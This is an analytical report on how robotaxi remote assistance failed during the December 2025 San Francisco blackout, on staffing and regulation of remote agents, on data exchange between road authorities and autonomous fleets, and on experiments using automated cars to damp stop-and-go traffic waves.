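In San Francisco, three weeks before the agent gave the wrong answer in Austin, agents could not answer fast enough. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested an agent's confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these requests when its service was smaller, and the system had worked during smaller power cuts.

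By evening, requests were reaching Waymo's remote agents faster than they could answer them, and cars stood at junctions while they waited. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 robotaxis entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more at the peak of the outage. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

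For the remaining stops, someone had to fetch the car. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 of these retrievals, at least two of them by the city's emergency crews. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Waymo's Sam Cooper told a hearing in March, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

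The 96% figure offers limited reassurance, because a stop that ended without help could still have lasted half an hour. Waymo would not tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had also refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

#### What went wrong

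Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggested a weakness in how the company sorted and assigned requests. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software handles each request separately. Smith also thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane until someone helps, in a way that a human driver would not.

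Waymo told the hearing that the power company had been too optimistic about when electricity would return, and that Waymo had let trips continue so that passengers could reach their destinations. Letting each trip continue was reasonable for the people already in the car, but together these decisions kept hundreds of cars in an area where every junction without working traffic lights could produce another request for remote assistance.

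#### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now message its whole fleet during a large power cut so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals, product director Chinmay Jain said at a hearing covered in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The company also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and gave its hotline staff more training, but it didn't say when it would have enough staff to answer faster.

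The new message removes the cause of this backlog, but only if it reaches the cars, and an earthquake that cuts the power could also disable the mobile network. Cars would cope better if they could infer a power cut from several dark signals in a row. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she and Koopman both call for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

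### How many agents are enough

Load, the average number of agents busy at once, is a far better measure of whether a company has enough staff than the ratio of cars to agents. It equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. In this example, Waymo supplied the figures of 3,000 cars, 70 agents and about 800 cars in the blackout, but the request rates and handling times are assumed.

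On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour and an agent needs 40 seconds to deal with it:

3,000 × 40 ÷ 3,600 = 33 busy agents.

In the outage, 800 cars each send six requests an hour, and each request takes 60 seconds because dark junctions are harder to judge. The other 2,200 cars carry on as usual:

(800 × 6 × 60 + 2,200 × 40) ÷ 3,600 = 104 busy agents.

The requests that arrive each minute take 104 minutes of work, but only 70 agents are available, so they complete 70 minutes of it. The remaining 34 would take the whole team about half a minute, so the wait for an answer grows by about half a minute every minute. After ten minutes, a car that sends a request waits about five minutes.

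The wait does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting does not send another request. If agents answer strictly in order and every car stands still until it gets its answer, the wait levels off at 400 seconds. Each outage car then sends a request every 1,000 seconds instead of every 600, and each of the others every 4,000 seconds instead of every 3,600:

800 × 60 ÷ 1,000 + 2,200 × 40 ÷ 4,000 = 48 + 22 = 70.

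At that point about 320 cars are waiting in the blacked-out area and about 220 in places where the power is on. Because the whole fleet shares one queue, the local emergency delays cars across the fleet. The real numbers would be lower, since the ADS resolves many requests itself, but the delays would spread in a similar way.

Answering requests from the other cities first would clear nearly all of those 220 cars. The wait in the blackout would rise only from 6 minutes 40 seconds to about 7 and a half minutes, with about 345 cars waiting there.

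#### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Load afterwards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 45 more agents | 104 of 115 | They have to start within minutes |
| Two requests an hour from each outage car instead of six | 51 of 70 | Cars must judge more dark junctions alone |
| One shared answer for each of 200 junctions, valid for 15 minutes | 38 of 70 | A wrong answer reaches about six cars |
| Parking half of the 800 cars | 64 of 70 | Passengers lose their rides and cars need kerb space |

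Extra staff are the most flexible remedy, because they can help with an emergency that nobody foresaw, but they are expensive. A company would have to employ about 210 more people to keep 45 more on duty at all hours, if each spends 36 hours a week at a screen, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Staff on call at home would cost less but might arrive after the streets had jammed.

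Cars can share an answer about a fact that is the same for every car, such as a dark signal, but not about whether it is safe to cross now. The shared answer for each junction also needs to be refreshed from time to time in case the power has come back.

When other cities are served first, about 345 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment, waiting for assistance. If the company withdrew 345 cars early and parked them, the load would fall to 70 and the other 455 could keep driving with little or no growth in the queue. The same number of cars would be stationary, but at the kerb instead of at junctions.

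I would therefore reduce the questions first, because that takes only a message, and start withdrawing cars before all the agents are busy. Zoox already does something like this. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre.

The calculation also needs updating as the fleet grows. Waymo's staffing figures date from February 2026, and its fleet has grown since. At the assumed request rate, the 20,000 cars Waymo plans for the end of 2027 would keep 222 agents busy on a normal day. Waymo says that its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, but a new city or road type could temporarily raise the rate again.

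### How much one person can handle

Researchers who study teams of robots use a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood described in 2004. Fan-out is one plus the time a robot can work alone divided by the time a person needs to help it. With the values above, one agent could serve 90 cars on a normal day but only 10 in the blackout.

Fan-out is an upper limit, because people need time to work out what is going on. In 2008 Cummings and Paul Mitchell added this time and the time spent in queues to a simulation of people controlling several drones. The number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. In a 2007 experiment with simulated missiles, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that performance dropped once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, a team of 70 agents reaches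 its limit at a load of 49, and the blackout would have required about 150 agents instead of 105. These figures are only a guide, because responding to requests from cars is a different job from controlling drones or missiles.

Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness has three parts: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver approaching a junction builds this awareness over several seconds. A remote agent joins partway through, cannot feel the car move and often cannot hear the sounds around it. Video from the few seconds before the request would help the agent notice and understand what is there, and in Austin it might have shown the bus stopping and its arms coming out. Watching it would slightly delay the agent's answer, but the delay is worthwhile when the car has already stopped safely.

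Unlike safety drivers, remote agents are alerted by a request when they need to pay attention. Their typical problem is haste. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, and in a backlog correctness would suffer. A company can check whether this happens by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the normal flow of requests, without telling the agents which ones they are. That would also replace the assumed error rate of one in 100 with a measured rate for each type of question.

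Working hours vary a lot between companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, according to Interiano, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they feel tired, and the software passes their work to someone else. In an emergency like the blackout, tired agents would be logging out when the queue was longest, so Waymo needs people to replace them.

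### Rules for remote staff

Under California's new rules, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft would have required permits for both jobs. The final rules also set training standards for both. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that some provisions applied at once and others would follow in stages.

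The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. At the March hearing, San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 53-minute wait during the blackout with the 30 seconds that state law would allow. A company can meet that limit only if different staff answer its hotline and assist its cars, since both jobs get busy at the same time.

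The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance, though Zoox must meet training and reporting conditions under an NHTSA exemption. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

Germany sets stricter requirements for the person assisting the vehicle. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres remotely. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Since December 2025, Germany has also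 allowed remote driving in approved areas as a five-year trial.

Japan has allowed driverless services under permit since April 2023. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely and must end the automated service if the monitoring equipment fails. A remotely monitored service in Japan therefore cannot legally continue without its remote link, whereas Waymo's cars can continue for a time without one.

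In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places the main duty on a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during a trip when nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised against letting anyone abroad remotely drive a car on British roads, partly because the police would struggle to prosecute a driver in another country. An overseas adviser whose wrong answer caused a crash would be just as hard to prosecute.

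## Exchanging data and instructions with the road authority

A remote adviser who knows that the city has closed a street can respond quickly to a car's request for advice, and a car that has the closure in its route plan may never need advice. Some of this information reaches cars directly by V2X radio, but most goes from a public computer to the operating company's servers and then to the cars over the mobile network. Police officers and firefighters also give instructions by hand signal, voice or telephone.

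### The links, one by one

The delays in this table are rough.

| Message | Sender and content | Usual delay | Typical error | If it is missing or conflicts with the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal phase and timing (SPaT) | Roadside unit: state of each signal, time left | Tenths of a second | Wrong time left | Obey the lights that the cameras detect |
| Road layout (MAP) | Roadside unit: lanes, and which signal governs each | Weeks or more after the road changes | Lane paired with the wrong signal | Use the stored map and cameras, and ignore SPaT too |
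| Work-zone feed | Road authority: place, times, closed lanes | Minutes to hours | Wrong start time or position | Stay out if either the feed or the cones show a closure |
| Digital traffic rules | City or state: speed limits, turn bans, loading hours | Days to weeks | Record differs from the street sign | Follow the stricter rule |
| Emergency-vehicle alert | Fire engine, ambulance or police car: position, direction | Seconds | No transmitter, or one left on | Detect sirens and flashing lights |
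| Order to avoid an area | Emergency services: boundary, duration | Minutes | Boundary too small or out of date | Keep clear of any scene the sensors detect |
| Fleet report | Operating company: stopped cars, hazards | Seconds to months | Late or incomplete | The authority relies on patrols and phone calls |

### Signals and junction layouts

Roadside units broadcast SPaT ten times a second and MAP once a second, according to *A Digital Twin Framework for Physical-Virtual Integration in V2X-Enabled Connected Vehicle Corridors* (2024). The car needs both because SPaT gives the signal's state and MAP shows which lane that state applies to.

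*Real-World Data Inspired Interactive Connected Traffic Scenario Generation* (2024) prints a decoded SPaT message from one junction. Two signals have 29.6 seconds of protected green left, and the next two to change will stay red for another 34.6 seconds. The five-second difference allows for the amber light and a short period when every signal is red. A car approaching one of the green signals at 50 km/h from 350 metres away would arrive in about 25 seconds, so it could hold its speed and should still have a green light.

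That forecast is reliable only if the signal follows a fixed plan. Many controllers end a green light early when no more traffic is coming, or change the sequence for a fire engine. The message therefore includes a status field. According to *Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT) Message*, this field shows whether the signal responds to traffic, whether an emergency vehicle has priority and whether a fault has set the lights flashing.

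The radio message and the lights can also disagree briefly when the signal changes. ITE's *CTI 4501 v01.01*, a guide to connected junctions from an American association of transport professionals, has an annex on this delay. At 50 km/h a car travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so it can ignore a mismatch that short. If the mismatch lasts two seconds, something is wrong, and the car should rely on the lights alone.

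Lanes are fairly easy to survey accurately. *Assessment of U.S. Department of Transportation Lane-Level Map for Connected Vehicle Applications* (Hu, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) checked the government's free mapping tool against surveyed points and found a horizontal accuracy of 17 centimetres, with no error above 30 centimetres. Keeping the layout up to date is harder. If a city turns a through lane into a turning lane and nobody edits the MAP message, the car matches an accurate position to the wrong signal.

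Junctions in different places also sometimes use the messages differently. *UDOT Test Results* attributes this to gaps in the message standard, which let deployments differ while complying with it. Software that works in Utah may therefore misread messages from a junction in Virginia. In 2017, *Estimating Phase Duration for SPaT Messages* reported that no American junction broadcast either message. Utah DOT (2026) has since finished the first stage of a federally funded project on junctions that broadcast both, along with corrections to satellite positions. It uses these broadcasts mainly to warn human drivers.

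### Roadworks and traffic rules

The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common American format for publishing roadworks. A feed gives the location, dates and closed lanes of each work zone, and can mark whether anyone has verified the start time. According to USDOT, the federal transport department, the working group behind the format issued its last version, 4.2, in February 2023. ITE's *CWZ Implementation Guide and Standard* is based on that version and is meant to fill the gaps that early users found.

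According to Colorado's answers in ITE's *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025), control-room staff record planned roadworks, and software then adds data from speed-reduction forms, connected arrow boards (trailers with a large flashing arrow) and the protective trucks that follow moving crews. Data from an arrow board correct the recorded location, and the feed keeps listing the closure past its planned end while the board stays on. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) describes two other sources, phone apps on which workers check in and software that recognises roadworks in dashcam pictures.

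Without such devices, the feed mostly contains planned work. If rain cancels the job, cars avoid an open road, and if the crew starts early, the feed shows a closed lane as open. A transmitter at the site can send data directly to vehicles without going through the server. Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* notes that SAE published a road safety message in May 2023, which suits this purpose. The message reaches only vehicles that are within radio range and have a receiver.

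Permanent rules need a digital form as well. A sign that bans cars from a street "8.15–9.00, school days, except permit holders" is hard for a camera to read at 30 km/h, and the car also needs the school calendar. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require local authorities to supply their traffic orders as data. But authorities drafted many older orders as prose or maps, and the signs on the street may no longer match them. A car that follows the stricter of the order and the sign shouldn't break the law, though it will sometimes annoy the drivers behind it.

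### A lane that closes at 22:00

At 22:00, half an hour earlier than planned, a contractor closes one lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. A robotaxi arrives at 22:10, before the feed updates at 22:20.

| Layer | When it can help | What it must catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of planned works | Before the trip | A closure due at 22:30, with a margin for an early start | Nobody booked the works |
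| Connected arrow board | From 22:01 | The real start time | No signal, or a feed that merges the data too slowly |
| Earlier cars in the fleet | Before 22:10 | Cones that are not on the map | No car has passed yet |
| The car's own sensors | 22:10 | The arrow, signs and cones | A lorry blocks the view |
| Remote adviser | Once the car has stopped | A layout the car cannot interpret | A poor picture or a wrong answer |
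| Updated feed | From 22:20 | Cars that arrive later | Too late for this one |

At 45 mph, with one second to react and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 70 metres to stop, so it has to identify the cones from at least that far away. If the planned-works list, the arrow board and the earlier cars all fail to provide a warning, the car has only its sensors. Its approval for this road therefore can't assume that any of the other sources work.

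Sharing detections within the fleet still helps a lot. If one of the company's cars passes every two minutes, ten arrive before the feed updates. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of missing the cones, at least one would enter the closed lane on about one such night in 100. If the first car to detect the cones warns the others in time, that falls to about one night in 1,000.

The feed will also be late in the morning, still showing the lane as closed after the crew reopens it at 05:00 and the car's cameras find no cones. The car should stay out of the lane even then, because using another one has little downside and someone may still be collecting equipment. It should therefore treat a lane as closed if either outside data or its own sensors show it as closed.

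### How much the road should do for the car

Waymo's cars have to drive safely without roadside equipment. China's government is promoting what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, which divides the work between cars, roadside equipment and cloud computers. Cameras, radar and lidar on poles detect road users, and computers at the roadside and in a regional cloud platform merge the results. Equipped cars receive the merged results along with signal timings. In July 2024, five ministries selected 20 cities and groups of cities for a pilot. In 2021, Baidu had already introduced Apollo Air, a test system that drove cars using roadside sensors alone.

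The best argument for roadside sensors is that they can detect what a car can't. If a car passes a stopped bus at 40 km/h and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car needs 16 metres to stop, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It hits her at about 24 km/h. A camera across the street might detect her three seconds earlier. Even with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would have another 30 metres in which to brake and would stop easily.

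But a car without data from roadside sensors can pass the bus at 25 km/h, a speed at which it can stop in under 8 metres. When a car can detect that its view is blocked, roadside sensors mainly let it go faster. They improve safety more when the car detects no reason to slow down.

Pilot results support a limited benefit from sharing roadside sensor data with cars. Haibao Yu and colleagues published a dataset in 2022 from Beijing's test zone, where roadside units and a car recorded the same junctions. A detector that used only the car's lidar had an average precision, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, of about 48%. Adding the roadside unit's list of objects raised the score to about 56%, and merging the raw lidar data raised it to about 63%. When the object list arrived roughly 0.2 seconds late, the score was about 53%, even after a correction for the delay.

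The Beijing zone, which had equipped 329 junctions over 60 square kilometres, also reported that adaptive signals cut average delay by about 28% and queues by about 30%. Those gains came from retiming the lights, so they help justify the equipment but do not show that driverless cars crash less.

Roadside and self-sufficient designs differ most in cost. A roadside camera costs a city the same whether ten equipped cars pass or ten thousand, and it can serve human drivers too. Each self-sufficient car needs a full set of sensors, but it can drive outside the equipped district, and one company is responsible if it fails. A dirty lens on a roadside camera gives every passing car the same error, and the city, the equipment supplier and the carmaker may blame one another. Wuhan is one of the pilot cities, but nobody has published the cause of its robotaxi outage, so the outage can't be used as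 evidence against the roadside approach.

The sensible way to combine the designs is to let a car use roadside data to drive faster only while it can confirm that the data are fresh. When fresh data stop arriving, the car slows to a speed its own sensors can support. A network failure then slows a district's traffic instead of stopping it.

### When a person directs the traffic

Waymo (2024) said it had developed a feature that responds to first responders' hand signals in real time. Its record since then has been mixed. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes a Waymo car in Los Angeles that drove through a junction blocked by police cars, past officers who had a suspect at gunpoint. The officers had to order the car to leave. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles in Austin have ignored police officers.

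A traffic break is harder still to recognise. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves across all lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind it and give a crew ahead time to clear debris. There is no sign or cone, and the road in front is empty. Software that treats the patrol car as one slow vehicle will find a free lane beside it. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that a Waymo car failed to recognise a highway patrol blockade on Interstate 280.

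In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke a Cruise car's front window to stop it from driving over their hoses at a fire. Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to developers in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* quotes his examples, which include cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to recognise flares, smoke and fire. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) adds that he refused to accept such scenes as rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 covers weaknesses of this kind.

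OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a Waymo car blocked emergency crews for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote worker asked an officer for identification. In March 2026, an autonomous car blocked an ambulance at a shooting in Austin. The longest of these delays held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout. None of these accounts shows that the wait harmed a patient.

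Electronic alerts from emergency vehicles could prevent some of this. A fire engine at 70 km/h covers 300 metres, a plausible radio range in a city, in about 15 seconds. That gives a robotaxi time to pull over if there is a gap at the kerb. An alert sent through the mobile network can arrive earlier, but a small position error may make the engine appear to be on a parallel street. The car still needs microphones and cameras to detect emergency vehicles without a transmitter.

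Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies. Training helps an officer who has to move a car by hand, but the first officer to arrive may not have been trained. Training also takes public staff away from other work. SFCTA reports that San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars. Smith argues that emergency crews in such cities are effectively subsidising the industry. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport departments, says cities generally pay for their robotaxi work from existing general funds.

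### Orders to stop, move or stay away

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies that run cars without a person aboard to keep a free emergency telephone line, which a remote worker with an overview of the fleet must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside the car must also be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds through the car's two-way voice link, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw. That worker must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

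If "or" means that one of the three is enough, a company could comply with a car that only stops, even if it is blocking an ambulance. The state's new regulations go further by requiring that remote staff be able both to immobilise the car and to follow first responders' instructions, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Following those instructions may be difficult for companies whose cars can reject an adviser's suggestion. If a car has an override for manual driving, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

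Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department reworded its draft after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. A company can meet the two-minute limit and still have a car in the area eight minutes after the official sends the message, because a car 500 metres inside the boundary needs six minutes to get out in traffic moving at 5 km/h.

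A fire department that wants to send such messages has to give notice first, and the company then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. Cities would therefore do well to give notice now rather than wait for an emergency. Matthew Wansley, Bryant Walker Smith's co-author, also wants regulators to make companies take part in emergency simulations, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

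Cities can prepare more for planned events. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in a parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours. In October the city kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and much of the waterfront during Fleet Week, its naval festival and air show, as KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported. The city had used such restrictions for other large events, but not for previous Fleet Weeks.

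Federal law does not yet impose similar requirements. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that NHTSA's letter set no performance standard and was not a binding rule. Representative Mullin's bill would require a 30-second hotline nationwide and let authorities close an area to autonomous vehicles for up to 72 hours, giving companies two minutes to comply. Companies that failed to comply would face civil penalties. The main sanction in California's statute itself is that a company can't renew or expand its permit without certifying that it complies with the telephone, voice-link and override rules.

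### What the fleet reports back

An operating company knows where each of its cars has stopped, but the traffic management centre usually doesn't unless a camera covers the spot or somebody calls. An opinion article, Streetsblog USA's *We Must Price and Manage The Curb* (2026), complains that robotaxis sit in metered spaces that no city system shows as occupied. A live feed of stopped cars, with their position, the lane they block and the expected recovery time, would let the centre warn traffic or send a crew. The feed could also include hazards that cars discover, such as the cones at 22:01. Companies worry about revealing their fleet's movements to competitors, but anyone on the road can already see a car that is blocking a lane.

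California's new reporting requirements are meant for regulators instead. Companies must report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once. The definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. It would have excluded more than 96% of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves.

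Police can report a car for a traffic violation by issuing a notice of noncompliance. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no specified penalty. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not find out if a company fails to forward the notice.

### False messages

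V2X transmitters sign their messages because a forged one could do damage long before anyone noticed. The roadside unit computes a digital signature with a secret key, and the car checks it against a certificate from an authority it trusts. If someone changes the message on the way, the check fails. A time stamp lets the car reject a green-light message that an attacker has recorded and replayed during the next red, provided that the clocks in the car and the roadside unit are right. ITE's draft *CTI 4501 Security Implementation Guide* (2026) covers time sources as well as the SPaT, MAP and position-correction messages.

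A signature proves who sent a message, but a hacked or badly configured signal controller can still sign a false green-light message. If the car's cameras detect the red light, the car stops. But if a lorry blocks their view and the car relies on the radio message, it could enter the junction at full speed across traffic that also has a green light. A car should therefore never enter a junction on the basis of a radio message alone. A false red-light message mostly causes delay, though sudden braking could lead to a rear-end collision.

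A false closure is less dangerous for each car but can affect hundreds at once. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart and made Google Maps show a traffic jam on an empty street. Every phone was genuine, so checking their identities would not have exposed the trick. Similarly, someone with a stolen password for a work-zone feed could falsely report a bridge closed and send a whole fleet through one residential street. The company can limit the harm by checking the reported closure against what its cars detect nearby, spreading diverted cars over several routes, and asking the control room about any closure that would divert more than, say, 50 cars.

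Emergency orders are the hardest to authenticate, because checking takes time that the crew may not have. California lets officials send geofencing messages by any "commonly available" method, which could include an ordinary email. In Dallas, the request for identification added to the delay. The amount of checking should depend on the harm a false order could do. Moving a car 30 metres out of a fire engine's way is low-risk if the car's sensors confirm that the path is clear, so the agent can do that first and check the caller afterwards. An order to unlock the doors or hold a car with a passenger inside could help a robber, so the agent should confirm it first with the dispatch centre, on a number that the company and the city exchanged beforehand.

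## Using automated vehicles to control traffic flow

Road authorities mostly send automated cars information for their own trips, such as closures and signal timings. They could also send the cars a speed to hold, chosen to help the drivers behind them. Experiments show that one such car can ease a jam over a few hundred metres. Showing that a fleet speeds up a whole road is much harder, and robotaxis also add traffic.

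### Why jams form without an obstacle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track in Japan, 230 metres around, and asked the drivers to drive at a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then small differences in speed grew until some cars briefly stood still, although the track had no junction, merge or obstacle. Cars kept joining the back of the jam and leaving its front, so the jam moved backwards, about as fast as jams do on a highway. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave.

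A traffic wave forms because drivers react late. When one driver slows down, the next notices a moment later, after the gap has already narrowed, and must brake a little harder. A line of cars is "string stable" if a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car, and unstable if it grows.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a simple equation for how one car follows another:

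acceleration = α × (V(s) − v)

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap ahead, V(s) is the speed the driver thinks suits that gap, and α is how strongly the driver corrects a difference between v and V(s). Suppose V(s) = (s − s₀) ÷ T, where s₀ is the gap at a standstill and T is the time gap the driver adds to it. The line is then string stable if T is at least 2 ÷ α. If α is 1 per second, a driver who is 2 metres per second too slow accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and T must be at least 2 seconds for the line to be string stable.

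Now let the first car speed up and slow down by 2 km/h every 15 seconds:

| Time gap T | Change from one car to the next | Swing at the 20th car behind | Swing at the 50th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Grows by 3.3% | 3.8 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 2.5 s | Shrinks by 16% | 0.06 km/h | Practically none |

Real drivers also respond to the speed of the car ahead, so the exact limit differs, but longer gaps and quicker corrections both help. Automation doesn't guarantee either. George Gunter and colleagues tested the adaptive cruise control of seven 2018-model cars and found that all seven were string unstable.

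### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. They told the drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and close any gap that opened. Once a wave had formed, one controlled car began to hold roughly the average speed of the traffic. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car braked, so the controlled car and those behind it barely had to brake.

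| How the car kept its speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, with a target speed from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, with a target speed from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Computer, using its own average over 38 seconds | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

These figures compare the best controlled period of each run with the period when the wave was present. The calming effect is convincing, because it appeared in all three runs and the waves returned in the first two when control ended. The gain in throughput is much less convincing. In the first run, throughput was highest, at 2,133 cars an hour, in the 104 seconds after the driver took back control. In the third run, it was 2,160 cars an hour before the wave formed and only 1,711 under control.

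The target speed also has to be right. At 7.5 metres a second, the first car matched the traffic almost exactly. At 8 metres a second, it kept catching up with the car ahead and had to slow down, and a wave came back.

The method looks more effective on a ring than it would on an open road. The traffic that the controlled car has smoothed eventually comes round in front of it, whereas on an open road new waves keep arriving from ahead. The ring also had a single lane, so nobody could change lanes into the gap in front of the controlled car.

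### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

To test the idea in real traffic, a group of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES sent 100 cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy, estimates that the cars made up more than 2% of the traffic around them. People steered the cars while software influenced the speed.

Lee and colleagues explain that a central computer calculated target speeds from the cars' own speed reports, sent every second, and a commercial service's average speeds for stretches of about half a mile, which arrived roughly three minutes late. A jam moving backwards at 18 km/h covers 900 metres in that time, so the computer had to estimate its current position. In 97 of the cars, a small onboard computer then operated the cruise-control buttons electronically. It could change the set speed and choose a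 gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds, but the factory cruise control still kept the car from hitting the one in front.

In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) measured how one of the other three cars affected a single traffic wave. The car, a Toyota, calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. One would keep it safe if the car ahead braked to a halt, one would bring it to the target speed, and one would respond smoothly to the car ahead. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle nearby.

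The variance of speeds was 52% lower among cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and over the full 1,400 metres behind the Toyota, the variance was 5% higher than ahead of it.

That range suggests how many controlled cars a road would need. If a congested lane holds 50 cars per kilometre, 600 metres holds 30 of them, so one car in 30 would have to be controlled, with the controlled cars evenly spaced. At 2%, the controlled cars would be a kilometre apart on average, far enough for waves to grow back between them.

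*Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), a mathematical study, cites the ring and Nashville experiments as field evidence for the method. Benjamin Seibold, one of the leaders of CIRCLES, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that automated vehicles used this way "will not eliminate congestion" but would make trips steadier and save fuel.

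### Checking that the gain is real

Comparing cars ahead of and behind the controlled car avoids day-to-day differences. But the two groups are on different parts of the road, and one may be closer to the cause of the jam. Hayat and colleagues therefore also looked at a lane without a controlled car, where the wave passed through without weakening. Their evidence for a local effect is good, though it comes from one wave.

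A fleet's effect on the whole road needs a different test, because nobody can observe the same rush hour without the fleet. The authority could switch control on and off on randomly chosen days. Suppose average travel time varies by 10% from day to day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, the authority would need about 175 days with control and 175 without. With five days of each, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 18% or more.

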